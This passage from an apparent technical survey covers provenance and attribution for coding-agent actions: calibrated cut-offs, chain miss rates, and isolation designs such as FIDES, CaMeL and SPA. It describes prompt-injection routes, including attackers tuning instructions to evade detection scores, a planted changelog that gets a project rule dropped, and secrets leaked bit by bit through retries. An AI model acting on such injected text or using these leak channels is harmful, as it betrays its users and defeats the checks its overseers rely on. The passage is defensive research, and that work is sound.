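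Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can set such a cut-off. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe its most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which holds back some labelled cases to calibrate the scores. Xu and colleagues adapt it to model calls:

1. Collect recorded calls from *n* separate projects, with labels for the inputs that reached the output. Leave out any project that helped to train the scoring method.
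2. From each project, pick at random one place in the code that calls the model and has at least one true influence. Then pick one of its true influences at random and compute its score.
3. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a target miss rate *α* and compute *k* = ⌊*α*(*n* + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The cut-off is the *k*-th lowest score.
5. For each new call, record an edge from every source that scores at or above the cut-off.

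Suppose 19 projects supply these scores, which are invented:

−0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 1.4, 1.8, 2.1, 2.5, 2.9, 3.2, 3.6, 3.9, 4.3, 4.6, 5.0, 5.4, 5.9, 6.3, 6.8, 7.5

For a 10% miss rate, *k* = 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the cut-off is 0.3. Suppose that in the example session the test log scores 5.2, `config.py` 4.7, the user's request 2.4, `AGENTS.md` 0.6, the README −0.1 and the changelog −5.9. The choice of *α* then determines which edges the record contains.

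| Target miss rate | *k* | Cut-off | Sources that get an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | −0.8 | All except the changelog |
| 10% | 2 | 0.3 | Test log, `config.py`, request, `AGENTS.md` |
| 20% | 4 | 1.4 | Test log, `config.py`, request |

Suppose we rank the score of a new true influence among the 19 old ones. If the new case is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The rule misses it only if it takes one of the two lowest places, so the chance of a miss is 2/20, or 10%. This result doesn't depend on how the method computes its scores.

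The miss-rate guarantee depends on the cases being exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. Several influences from one project aren't exchangeable with one from a new project, because they share a prompt template and a method tends to miss them together. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, studied the same problem in medical databases with many observations of each patient. One of their solutions is to draw one case per group. Xu and colleagues extend that argument with a proof that allows any amount of dependence within a project.

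The smallest miss rate that *n* projects can support is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 1% target requires at least 99 projects. With 19, a 1% target gives *k* = 0, so there is no cut-off and the rule keeps every link.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The rule guarantees the miss rate only on average over new cases and possible calibration sets, so any one calibration set may give a higher or lower rate. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution. For a 1% target with 1,000 projects, it implies that the true miss rate will lie between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. A more cautious recorder can choose a cut-off whose miss rate has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the target, which with 1,000 projects is the sixth-lowest score instead of the tenth.

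The guarantee applies to the average miss rate, so it doesn't tell you how likely a miss is for a single write. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) notes that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data. An average can also hide a group of cases that the method nearly always gets wrong. If 5% of true influences are rules like the one in `AGENTS.md`, a method could miss 20% of them and still meet a 1% target overall, provided it caught all the others.

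*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies a related setting, in which controllers block a tool call's argument when untrusted text seems to have changed it. On one benchmark of attacks, a controller with a single 10% budget for all arguments kept the overall failure rate at 2.9%, yet it let through every attacked argument that set an action's destination, such as a payee's account. The paper recommends a separate cut-off for each role that an argument can play, but rare roles then have too few cases. Credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, and the smallest miss rate that the data could support averaged from 6.7% to 63.6%, depending on the model.

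A recorder could treat groups of links differently. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* takes a similar approach to operating-system logs, which can simplify typical events heavily but should keep anomalous ones in full. For example, an agent's recorder might discard low-scoring links from the project's own files but keep every link from a web page.

A cut-off's known miss rate also holds only to the extent that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Results from short prompts in ordinary programs are weak evidence of the miss rate at an agent's two-hundredth step. Inputs written to deceive break the resemblance altogether, because an attacker can try many versions of an instruction and use whichever gets the lowest score, and nobody selected the calibration cases that way. Rahman and colleagues tested an attacker who picks the least detectable of several successful prompts,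 and their cut-offs still kept misses within the allowed rate. They call this compliance in practice and reserve the word "certificate" for cases that match the calibration data.

Finally, the miss rate is measured against the labels, so if the judges who labelled the calibration data overlooked a kind of influence, failures to detect it aren't counted. The planted values described earlier provide a partial check. Sightline still found all 476 of them at the 1% cut-off, which puts its miss rate for copied values below 3% on each model with 95% confidence.

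### How many spurious links the cut-off removes

The guarantee holds even for a useless score. If a method gave every source a random number, a cut-off set for a 1% miss rate would still miss only 1% of true influences, but it would also discard only about 1% of the spurious links. A better score lets a recorder discard more spurious links at the same miss rate.

Xu and colleagues gave every method the same 1% calibration. They split the 2,103 families of repositories at random into a calibration half and a test half, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. They then repeated the test with cut-offs from the older collection of calls. The table gives the percentage of spurious links removed.

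| Method and source of the cut-off | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, same collection | 65.6 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 43.9 |
| Best rival, same collection | 29.4 (RTBAS) | 22.4 (AttnTrace) | 37.7 (AT2) | 26.8 (RTBAS) |
| Sightline, older collection | 56.2 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 43.8 |
| Best rival, older collection | 28.6 (RTBAS) | 29.9 (RTBAS) | 38.4 (AT2) | 36.1 (RTBAS) |

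Under the more cautious rule, which limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set, Sightline still removed 33.7–58.0%, compared with 18.2–24.4% for the best alternative.

Replacement had the highest Macro-F1 of the rival methods on the three pure transformers, but it removed at most 22.2% of spurious links here. With cut-offs from the older collection, it removed only 0.3% on Granite and 0.4% on Nemotron. That collection had only 152 to 155 families for calibration, so *k* was 1. A single true influence with an unusually low score then sets the cut-off for all links, which probably explains the drop. A method that classifies most links correctly can therefore still perform poorly at a strict miss rate, because its lowest scores for true influences determine the cut-off.

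This affects gradients most, because they shrink when the model is confident, even if the source decided the output. If more than 1% of true influences have scores near zero, the cut-off also falls to near zero and removes almost no spurious links. In its stronger form, Geometric Information Flow removed between 0.6% and 12.1% of spurious links.

A cut-off that misses 5% of true links overall can miss more among confident outputs. When Xu and colleagues set cut-offs on Qwen3-8B to miss 5% of all true links, Sightline missed 10.1% of those in the most confident fifth of outputs, leave-one-out missed 18.5% and Geometric Information Flow missed 27.4%. With a separate cut-off for each fifth, set to miss 1%, Sightline missed 0.73–0.94% in every fifth and still removed 42.5–61.0% of spurious links.

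### The share of unused inputs in agent sessions

These percentages apply only to the spurious links, and in the program calls only 12–14% of inputs were unused. If 130 of 1,000 links are spurious, linking every input gives a record that is 87% correct. A cut-off that removes 60% of the spurious links and misses 1% of the true ones raises this to 94%, but loses about nine true links. For calls like these, the gain may not justify the extra work.

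Agent sessions contain much more unused material, although nobody seems to have measured the share of inputs that had no influence on a given write. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, examined tool results in benchmark runs and counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a path or a number. By this measure, agents used 27% of the tokens in tool results and used nothing from 36% of the results. The count misses rules that an agent follows without mentioning them. But a result used for one write is still irrelevant to most of the others, so the share of unused inputs per write is probably well above 36%.

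*StateTape* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 48 tasks and stopped it at 403 points where it was about to edit. At those points, 73.4% of the tokens in the context were not needed to finish the task. The unneeded part grew from 4,400 tokens before the first edit to 23,000 after the thirtieth. Unneeded tokens can still influence an edit. Most of them were outdated copies of code that the agent had since changed, and an outdated copy can easily lead an agent to a wrong edit.

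*Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) reports that a tool called AgentDiet cut agents' input tokens by roughly 40–60%, and the agents performed about as well without the removed tokens. This supports the same conclusion, with the same reservation about need.

The next table shows how the unused share affects a record with 1,000 candidate links, using the same cut-off, which misses 1% of true links and removes 60% of spurious ones. The last row is the session from the first section, which had 40 reads and 25 writes, with each write depending on three reads.

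| Unused share of candidate links | True links kept | Spurious links left | Spurious share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 861 | 52 | 6% |
| 36% | 634 | 144 | 19% |
| 73% | 267 | 292 | 52% |
| 92.5% | 74 | 370 | 83% |

In the last row, the cut-off removes 555 spurious links and only one true link, but five of every six remaining links are still spurious. That record is good enough for listing the writes to check after a file turns out to be bad, but it explains any single edit poorly. Accepting more misses helps only a little. On Qwen3-8B, Sightline removed 76.4% of spurious links at the 5% miss rate, which in the last row would leave 218 spurious links and 71 true ones.

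### A test on agent tool calls

Xu and colleagues also tested the calibrated cut-off on an agent. They replayed 291 tool-call turns of a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo and compared the methods on a random 120 of them, which came from 106 runs and gave 517 pairs of an input and a tool call. They kept what each method had learned from the program calls and used the AgentDojo labels only to set and check the cut-offs. The calibration procedure treated each run as one project.

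The researchers set a target miss rate of 5%. They calibrated on four-fifths of the runs at a time, which was at most about 85 runs and too few to give a valid cut-off for a 1% target.

When a security system merges all labels, a tool call inherits excess labels from inputs it did not use. The test measured how much of this label creep each method removed. Sightline removed 50.0% of the excess labels and missed 3.9% of true links. AttnTrace removed 38.3%, and its gap with Sightline could be due to chance. The other six methods removed at most 15.7%.

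Xu and colleagues then applied a policy that blocks any call that has side effects and carries an untrusted label. With Sightline's labels, none of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got through. Leave-one-out, AT2 and Geometric Information Flow let through an average of 0.3 to 1.0 of the 34 calls when only the injected tool results counted as untrusted.

The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than a coding session. Each call had about four inputs, where a long session has dozens, and the attackers did not try to lower their scores. Sightline's ranking was also weaker here than on program calls, with an AUROC of 84.7 compared with 93.4–96.8, although the best rival reached only 75.8. Blocking an attack takes one correct label on one call, whereas tracing an edit back to a file may take a long series of correct links.

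### Misses along a chain

Suppose `config.py` led to a remark, the remark to a plan, the plan to a test script, and so on to a final write. A search back from the write finds the file only if the record contains every link between them. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) makes the same point about logs of interactions between agents, where one missing record on a path stops an auditor from tracing anything after it to its origin.

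If each link is missed independently with probability *α*, a chain of *L* links survives with probability (1 − *α*)^*L*.

| Links in the chain | 1% miss rate | 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

At the 5% miss rate of the AgentDojo test, the record would lose nearly two out of three chains of 20 links. Chains that long occur in long sessions. Park and colleagues had a language model mark which earlier turns each turn depended on, and the graphs were 7 levels deep in sessions under 25,000 tokens and 23 levels deep in those over 100,000.

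The harness logs some of the links, such as the one from a tool result to the request that produced it. If half the links in a 20-link chain come from the log, only ten depend on an estimate, and with a 5% miss rate per estimated link, the chance that the whole chain survives rises from 0.36 to 0.60. Lowering *α* also helps, but for a 20-link chain to survive 95% of the time, the miss rate per link has to be about 0.25%, which needs at least 399 calibration projects and leaves many more spurious edges.

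Misses are unlikely to be independent. If every link has the average miss rate of 1%, at most 20 × 1% = 20% of 20-link chains can break, even if the misses are correlated. At 5%, this limit is 100%, which is uninformative. Misses that cluster in the same few chains break fewer chains, but they make some kinds of influence almost untraceable. In Cai and colleagues' benchmark, seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses were flows in which the content was reworded over several steps.

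Chains of copying could be especially fragile, because a model that repeats a port number for the fifth time is usually certain of it, and Sightline has a 10.1% miss rate on the most confident outputs. At that rate, a chain of 20 links would stay intact only 12% of the time. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) reports how much clustered errors can matter in a system that labels the role of each tool-call argument. The system still scored 88% on its security measure when half the labels were wrong at random, but only 40% when every argument that names a target had the same wrong label.

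A second path from the file to the write can make up for a broken one. If `config.py` reached the final write through two separate 20-link chains with independent misses, at least one chain would be intact with probability 1 − (1 − 0.36)² = 0.59 at a 5% miss rate, and 0.97 at 1%. Agents often create such paths by reading the same thing twice. *TraceLite* (2026) found that 41.75% of one coding agent's observations overlapped with another observation in the same run.

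But the method has to be able to detect both copies. Leave-one-out gives each of two identical copies a score near zero, so it tends to miss both paths at once, and the second path doesn't improve the chance of detection. Sightline ranked duplicated content almost perfectly in the tests described earlier, so it is less likely to miss both copies together.

The paths also have to be separate. Park and colleagues found an average of 1.3 turns per level in the graphs of short sessions and 2.7 in those of long ones, but they interpret the width as independent subtasks, which needn't lead to the same write. Paths that do lead to the same write often share links, for example when the agent reads `config.py` twice, summarizes both readings in one remark and then works from the remark. If two paths are separate for ten links and share the last ten, the chance of tracing the write to the file at a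 5% miss rate per link is 0.50. Extra readings can't raise it above 0.60, the chance of detecting all ten shared links.

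## Limiting what the model sees so that the sources are known

The methods described so far estimate, after a write, which parts of a large context led to it. A harness can avoid much of this estimation by having the model produce the write in a fresh call whose prompt holds only a few chosen sources. Because the harness builds that prompt, nothing else in the session can reach the call directly. The main difficulty is then choosing which sources to include.

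### Regenerating the output from selected sources

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, developed this idea for security labels. Under conservative merge, one untrusted web page in the context makes the whole answer untrusted. Their method looks for a smaller set of documents that would have been enough, then has the model answer again from that set:

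1. Run the model on the full context to get an output *y*.
2. Take only the documents that a less restrictive label allows, and use teacher forcing to get the perplexity of *y*. Perplexity is the inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability per token, so it is 1 when the model is certain of every token. If it rises by no more than a tolerance *λ*, accept the label and try a still less restrictive one.
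3. Choose one of the least restrictive labels found and run the model again on only the documents it allows. This gives a new output *y*′.
4. Return *y*′ with that label and discard *y*.

The search in step 2 is an estimate and can be wrong. In the earlier 40-token edit, removing `config.py` lowered the log-probability by 2.9 nats, or about 0.07 nats per token. That would raise a perplexity of 1.10 only to 1.18. With *λ* = 0.2, the value Siddiqui and colleagues used in their agent test, the search would discard `config.py`.

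If a recorder stored that estimate for the original edit, the record would lack a true edge, and nobody would have reason to notice. With regeneration, the model writes a new edit without seeing the file, so the record correctly omits the edge. The new edit will probably be bad, because the model no longer knows what the constant is called, but a failing test can reveal that. Choosing the wrong sources can therefore make the edit worse, but it doesn't make the record false.

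Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search on Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. In the first test, the models answered 64 questions about invented people's identity numbers and birth dates, using 14 separately labeled documents per question. Some facts appeared in more than one document, so a question might be answerable from documents A, B and C or from A and D. For 86% of the questions, the search returned exactly the right combinations out of about 16,000 possible ones. Asking the model which documents it had used gave the right combinations for only 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger.

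The second test paired trustworthy and untrustworthy news articles on the same topic. Of 3,465 questions, 647 had answers that didn't need the untrustworthy article. The search identified 57% of these with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. When it chose a less restrictive label, it had dropped an article the answer needed in 23% and 19% of cases, respectively.

The third test used 40 short agent conversations, and in 20 of them the agent did not need the untrusted document. The search identified 17 of these 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Siddiqui and colleagues also compared the regenerated answers with reference answers, using a word-overlap score from 0 to 1. Leaving out the untrusted document changed the score by less than 0.03 when the document was unnecessary, but lowered it by 0.34 and 0.31 for the two models when it was necessary.

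With two labels, the search takes one extra scoring run and one regeneration. A provenance record needs a separate label for every file, and in the worst case the number of label combinations doubles with each added file. A recorder would therefore do better to pick the sources with one of the methods already described that take less compute, or let the agent name its sources, and keep only the regeneration step.

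### A fresh call in the example session

Suppose the harness starts a fresh call with the user's request, `AGENTS.md`, `config.py` and the current `client.py`. It has to include `client.py`, but the record already links that file to the new version. The model finds `connect(HOST, 8080)` in `client.py` and replaces the number with `PORT`, as before. The README could not have reached this call, so it could not have confirmed the port number for the call that wrote the edit.

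Limiting the input also makes the commit message easier to attribute. Both `config.py` and the README contain 8443, so leave-one-out scored both at about zero. If the harness passes only `config.py` to the call that writes the message, the 8443 in the message came from that file or from the model's own knowledge of common ports.

A write may not use every source in its prompt, so the record can still contain spurious edges. In the session with 40 reads and 25 writes, passing three sources to each write gives 75 candidate edges instead of 1,000. If the harness passed six sources to be safe when only three mattered, the record would contain 150 edges, half of them spurious. The calibrated Sightline cut-off left 444 edges in that session, 83% of them spurious.

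The extra computation is modest. Three sources of 5,000 tokens each make a prompt of 15,000 tokens, so 25 fresh calls process 375,000 tokens, about twice as many as the session itself. Reading attention in one pass per write would process 2.5 million tokens.

### Holding tool results in variables

Other designs keep the data away from the deciding model from the start. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, in which a planner model chooses the agent's next tool call. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents.

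If the task requires reading the contents, the planner sends a question and the variable to a separate model call that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label combines the labels of the planner's context and every variable the call received. This call is much like the fresh call above, and its request lists its sources.

For a provenance record, each file would have its own label, so the planner in the example session would receive names such as `#read_file_2` instead of file contents. It could call the second model to write the new lines from the variables that hold `AGENTS.md`, `config.py` and `client.py`. The links from those files to the new lines could then be read from that call.

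A planner that sees only variable names often can't decide what to do next. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one proposes a meeting. The planner has the second model answer yes or no, learns one bit about the emails from that answer, and then has the second model extract the details into a variable. FIDES can include an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source and reject free text.

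### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, removes even that bit from the planner. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it clearly. The planner sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, and a second model without tools reads any text that needs interpretation.

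In one example, the program reads the messages in a channel, has the second model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends a message to that address. Each value in the program is stored with its sources and the list of people allowed to read it. The interpreter can therefore trace the address to the channel without running any attribution method.

Even in an ordinary program, a value can depend on a file without containing anything from it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch it actually runs. Their example leaks a bank balance, but the same structure can hide the influence of `AGENTS.md`:

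```
inline_ok = True
use_name = True
if has_rule:          # read from AGENTS.md
    inline_ok = False
if inline_ok:
    use_name = False
```

When the rule is present, the program sets `inline_ok` to false and skips the last line. `use_name` stays true and gets no label, although the rule determined its value. A record built from these labels would have no edge to `AGENTS.md`.

SPA (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem. Its planner writes one complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language with only six kinds of step. A checker then gives every step inside a branch or loop the label of the condition that controls it. It checks both branches, and variables set inside a branch can't be used outside it, so the plan can't express the program above. SPA never sends errors or results back to the planner, which gets one attempt.

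SPA also covers results stored from earlier requests. The planner sees a description of each stored result, written by an earlier planner that hadn't seen the contents, and the program retrieves the value with its original label. In a test on tasks that spanned several requests, the agents completed 62.5% with descriptions only and 65.9% when the planner could read the stored values. Choosing sources by their descriptions is promising because the choice can't depend on what the stored results contain.

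### The cost in completed tasks

Most published evaluations report the combined drawbacks of keeping the data apart and refusing any action that breaks a security rule. A provenance record needs only the separation, because it can store a label without blocking any action. The table shows the two effects separately on AgentDojo, whose tasks involve simulated email, travel, banking and Slack. The CaMeL results come from reruns by Garby and colleagues.

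| Design and model | Tasks | Ordinary agent | Data kept apart | Rule-breaking actions also refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | All four areas | 84% | 61% | 50% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Banking | – | 67% | 38% |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | Banking | – | 71% | 38% |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | All four areas | – | 53% | 29% |

The rows aren't comparable because the models and tasks differ. The CaMeL figures come from only 16 tasks, each run three times, and have confidence intervals of more than 20 points either way. In all three systems, refusals account for a good part of the loss. SPA's checker rejected about 53% of plans, mostly because they passed an untrusted tool result to an action that required trusted input.

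How much separation reduces task completion depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, FIDES's completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than an ordinary agent's when neither refused anything. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the gap shrank to 6.3%. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the second model when it should have.

Planning in advance also requires knowing what a tool's output will look like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that two standard benchmarks left this out of their tool descriptions, so the researchers had to add the return format of every tool before CaMeL could do reasonably well. A banking tool's return format only has to be documented once, but the source files and test logs that a coding agent reads have no fixed format, so the second model would have to read nearly everything.

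### Influence through the choice of sources

The fresh call in the example session received the user's request and three files. If the agent that had read everything chose those files, the rest of the session still influenced the edit. The test log, for example, never entered the fresh call, but it is the reason the call edited `client.py` rather than another file.

An attacker can use the same route. Suppose the changelog says that `AGENTS.md` is obsolete. If the agent believes this, it leaves `AGENTS.md` out of the fresh call's context, and the call writes 8443 inline. The record has no edge for the changelog, even though it caused the rule violation.

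Siddiqui and colleagues' method has this weakness too, because it scores an output that the model wrote from the full context. The call that writes the returned answer sees only the documents the chosen label allows, but the choice of label depends on all the documents. Their statement that the answer depends only on the allowed documents, even when others are malicious, is therefore true only of that call. With only two labels this matters little. An untrusted document can make the search fall back to the full context, as they acknowledge, but it can't change the wording of an answer regenerated from trusted documents alone.

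If every file has its own label, the choice of sources can carry more information. There are 9,880 ways to choose three sources out of 40, which is enough for about 13 bits. That is too few to smuggle in a web address, but leaving out `AGENTS.md` takes only one bit.

The leak would grow if the agent wrote its own instructions for the fresh call, because anything it has read can shape the wording. The harness should therefore pass on the user's request and the files word for word. The leak would also grow if the agent could reject an edit and ask for another, because each rejection passes on a little more information. Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL, which lets the planner try again after a failure but doesn't track what the failure revealed. An attacker could extract a secret one bit at a time by repeating the attempt.

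Their own agent instead practises on made-up data until its program works, and only then runs the program on real data. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, about the same as CaMeL without refusals, given how few tasks there were. A coding agent would need a made-up repository with the same fault as the real one, which is hard to build before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

The designs differ in how much of this influence they prevent or record. FIDES limits what the planner learns, but its guarantee covers only direct flows of data, not what the data reveals through the agent's decisions. Costa and colleagues argue that covering this as well would be too restrictive. CaMeL and SPA have the planner make the plan before it reads anything, so file contents can't affect the plan.

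Data can still determine which part of the plan runs. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. CaMeL's planner, which never saw the file, wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so the file controlled what the agent did.

SPA's labels on conditions record this kind of influence. If the plan is "edit `client.py` if the test log shows a refused connection there", the edit gets the log's label as well as the labels of the files it uses. Those labels would give the edge between the test log and the edit without estimation.

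### Open-ended coding work

Applying SPA's rule to an ordinary coding agent would be the same as conservative merge. The agent chooses each action after reading everything before it, so every write would get the labels of all earlier reads.

The alternative is to plan the whole job in advance, but the user in the example session asked only for a working connection. The user didn't mention `config.py`, `AGENTS.md` or port numbers, and the fault might have been a firewall, an expired certificate or a server that wasn't running, so the plan would need a branch for each possible cause. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that users often give agents underspecified instructions and expect them to find further instructions while working.

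In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured how complex such plans are for agents that operate a desktop computer. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The researchers also describe tasks where the data itself specifies the sequence of actions as a fundamental limit of the approach. Debugging is often like that, since each test result determines what to look at next. Even in AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues classed 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as ones where the right sequence of calls depends on the data.

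A practical compromise for coding is to let the agent explore freely and use fresh calls only for writing. The exploring agent would return only the file to edit and a list of sources, and the harness would copy those sources into the fresh call. The direct sources of the text are then known, but the agent's reasons for choosing them still have to be estimated with the methods described earlier or merged conservatively.

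The fresh call also loses whatever the agent worked out while exploring. For a one-line fix this hardly matters, since the files contain all the model needs. After two hours of debugging, the most useful input may be the agent's own diagnosis, which draws on dozens of files and test runs. If the harness passes it on, the diagnosis is a known input to the fresh call, but the diagnosis's own sources have to be estimated.

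## Writing the result into a provenance record

Attribution results belong in a separate layer from the harness's log. The log lists everything in the context as `used`, and an attribution tool adds `wasDerivedFrom` lines to that separate layer. Anyone who later finds a mistake in those lines can withdraw them without changing the log.

### The example session in PROV

For the edit to `client.py`, the lower layer consists of the harness's `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` lines from the first section, with identifiers and attributes added. The record below is in PROV-N, the standard's text notation, and omits the namespace declarations. A dash stands for an omitted time.

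```
bundle harness-log
  activity(call6, [ex:model="model-A", ex:promptHash="7c1e90..."])
  used(u1; call6, request, -)
  used(u2; call6, AGENTS.md-v1, -)
  used(u3; call6, config.py-v1, -)
  used(u4; call6, README.md-v1, -)
  used(u5; call6, CHANGELOG.md-v1, -)
  used(u6; call6, test-log, -)
  used(u7; call6, client.py-v1, -, [prov:role="edited file"])
  wasGeneratedBy(g1; client.py-v2, call6, -)
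  wasDerivedFrom(d1; client.py-v2, client.py-v1, call6, g1, u7,
                 [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
endBundle
```

The prompt hash is a fingerprint of the exact prompt, so any change to the prompt changes it. The role on `u7` marks the old `client.py` as the editing tool's input, so the harness can also assert the derivation `d1` itself. `Revision` is PROV's type for a derivation whose result keeps substantial content from the original.

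The upper layer comes from the attribution tool. Its scores are the invented ones from the calibration example, here assigned to particular spans. Its cut-off is 0.3, which corresponded to a 10% miss rate in that example.

```
bundle estimates-1
  wasDerivedFrom(d2; client.py-v2, test-log, call6, g1, u6,
                 [ex:span="file path, replaced line", ex:score="5.2"])
  wasDerivedFrom(d3; client.py-v2, config.py-v1, call6, g1, u3,
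                 [ex:span="PORT in the import line", ex:score="4.7"])
  wasDerivedFrom(d4; client.py-v2, request, call6, g1, u1,
                 [ex:span="whole tool call", ex:score="2.4"])
  wasDerivedFrom(d5; client.py-v2, AGENTS.md-v1, call6, g1, u2,
                 [ex:span="start of the import line", ex:score="0.6"])
endBundle

entity(estimates-1, [prov:type='prov:Bundle',
  ex:method="attention classifier 1.2", ex:threshold="0.3",
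  ex:targetMissRate="0.10", ex:readerModel="model-A",
  ex:promptHash="7c1e90..."])
wasAttributedTo(estimates-1, attribution-tool)
```

The README and the changelog scored below the cut-off, so they appear only in the harness log. A working record would give each span as character positions in the tool call's arguments.

### Qualified derivations

In its shortest form, a derivation names two entities. Moreau and Missier also define a longer form, which PROV's web-ontology version calls a qualified derivation:

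wasDerivedFrom(*id*; *e2*, *e1*, *a*, *g2*, *u1*, *attributes*)

Here *e2* is the new entity, *e1* the source, *a* the activity that links them, *g2* the generation of *e2* and *u1* the usage of *e1*. Since each derivation can have its own identifier, the same two files can have several edges between them, one for each decision in the edit.

Naming the activity, the generation and the usage also lets a program check the edge by looking in the harness log for the `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` lines that the derivation implies. If an attribution tool credits a file that had already dropped out of the context, the log will have no line for the implied usage, so either the edge is wrong or the log is incomplete.

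The record may also omit the activity, which leaves open whether the derivation involved one activity or several. That would fit a case where `config.py` influenced the edit only through the agent's earlier remark. But if the recorder has both steps, it should store one edge from the remark to the file and another from the edit to the remark, because a reader can't recover the remark from a single edge from the edit to the file.

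An estimated edge needs at least these fields:

| Field | In the example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Target span | `PORT` in the import line | The edge appears to explain the whole edit |
| Method and version | Attention classifier 1.2 | Nobody can interpret the score, since each method has its own scale |
| Score | 4.7 | Nobody can apply a different cut-off later |
| Threshold | 0.3 | A narrow pass looks the same as a clear one |
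| Calibrated miss rate | 10% | Nobody can judge how much a missing edge means |
| Model version | The model that acted and the model that the tool read | A proxy's reading passes for the acting model's |
| Context hash | `7c1e90...` | Nobody can tell whether the tool scored the prompt that the model received |

Some edges also need a field for the replacement text or for the alternative that the model didn't write, such as `8443` for the edge to `AGENTS.md`.

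A record with a 1% miss rate can still consist mostly of spurious edges, but a reader could easily mistake the miss rate for the chance that a recorded edge is wrong. The record should therefore store the rate with the run that produced the edges, as in the example, and a display that shows it beside a single edge should explain what it means.

PROV has no built-in place for most of these fields. Its location attribute applies to entities, activities and usages but not to derivations, so the span needs an attribute of its own. Moreau and Missier allow such additions but give them no meaning, so two tools can exchange these edges reliably only if their makers agree on what the fields mean. Alternatively, each span can be a separate entity with a location. `PORT` could then have a derivation of type `Quotation`, PROV's term for copying all or part of a source. This is more precise, but it adds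 an entity for every span and a link from each one to its file.

### Recording who asserted an edge

The `bundle` lines in the example group statements under a name. A bundle is itself an entity, so the record can include who made it and when. In Moreau and Missier's example, Bob sees the first version of a report being created and Alice sees the second being derived from it. Each puts what they saw in a separate bundle attributed to them. An aggregator can merge the two into a third bundle, which is attributed to the aggregator and derived from the other two.

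An agent's record could have a bundle from the harness, one from each attribution run, one from the agent if it lists its own sources, and one from a human reviewer. When a better method becomes available, its results go into a new bundle, and the old one is kept. A program can then accept the harness's bundle in full, treat the agent's list as candidates to test, and ignore a run whose method turned out to be faulty.

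Merging bundles can lose the record of where each line came from. In the PROV example, the merged bundle doesn't show which lines were Bob's. A program that combines attribution runs should therefore copy the method, threshold and other shared fields onto each edge.

PROV has no statement for "was not derived from", so a missing edge could mean that the source scored low or that nobody scored it. The attribution tool should save all the scores in a file, including those below the cut-off, and the bundle's description can point to that file.

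A bundle's attribution also doesn't prove who wrote the bundle, since anyone who can change the file can change the name. In the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues treat a record's protection against modification as a separate property, which they call trace assurance. They found little reporting of tamper-evident records among the systems they reviewed. A digital signature on each bundle would help, though it wouldn't correct a mistaken estimate.

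### Three grades of edge

The layers give three grades of link between a source and a write.

- **Known by construction.** The harness carried out the step itself, as when the editing tool changed `client.py` or the harness pasted a file into a variable. No model's behaviour is in question.
- **Estimated.** An attribution method scored the source above its cut-off.
- **Possible.** The source was in the context, but it scored below the cut-off or nobody scored it.

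A write that the harness regenerated from a few chosen files falls between grades, since the model may have ignored some of them.

Possible links should stay as `used` lines. If they were written as `wasDerivedFrom` with a low score, any PROV program that doesn't recognise the score would read them as ordinary derivations. Linking the README to the new `client.py` with PROV's general `wasInfluencedBy` relation would also be wrong, since that relation asserts that some influence occurred. Cheney and colleagues do infer from `used` that the README influenced the call, but not that it influenced the file the call wrote.

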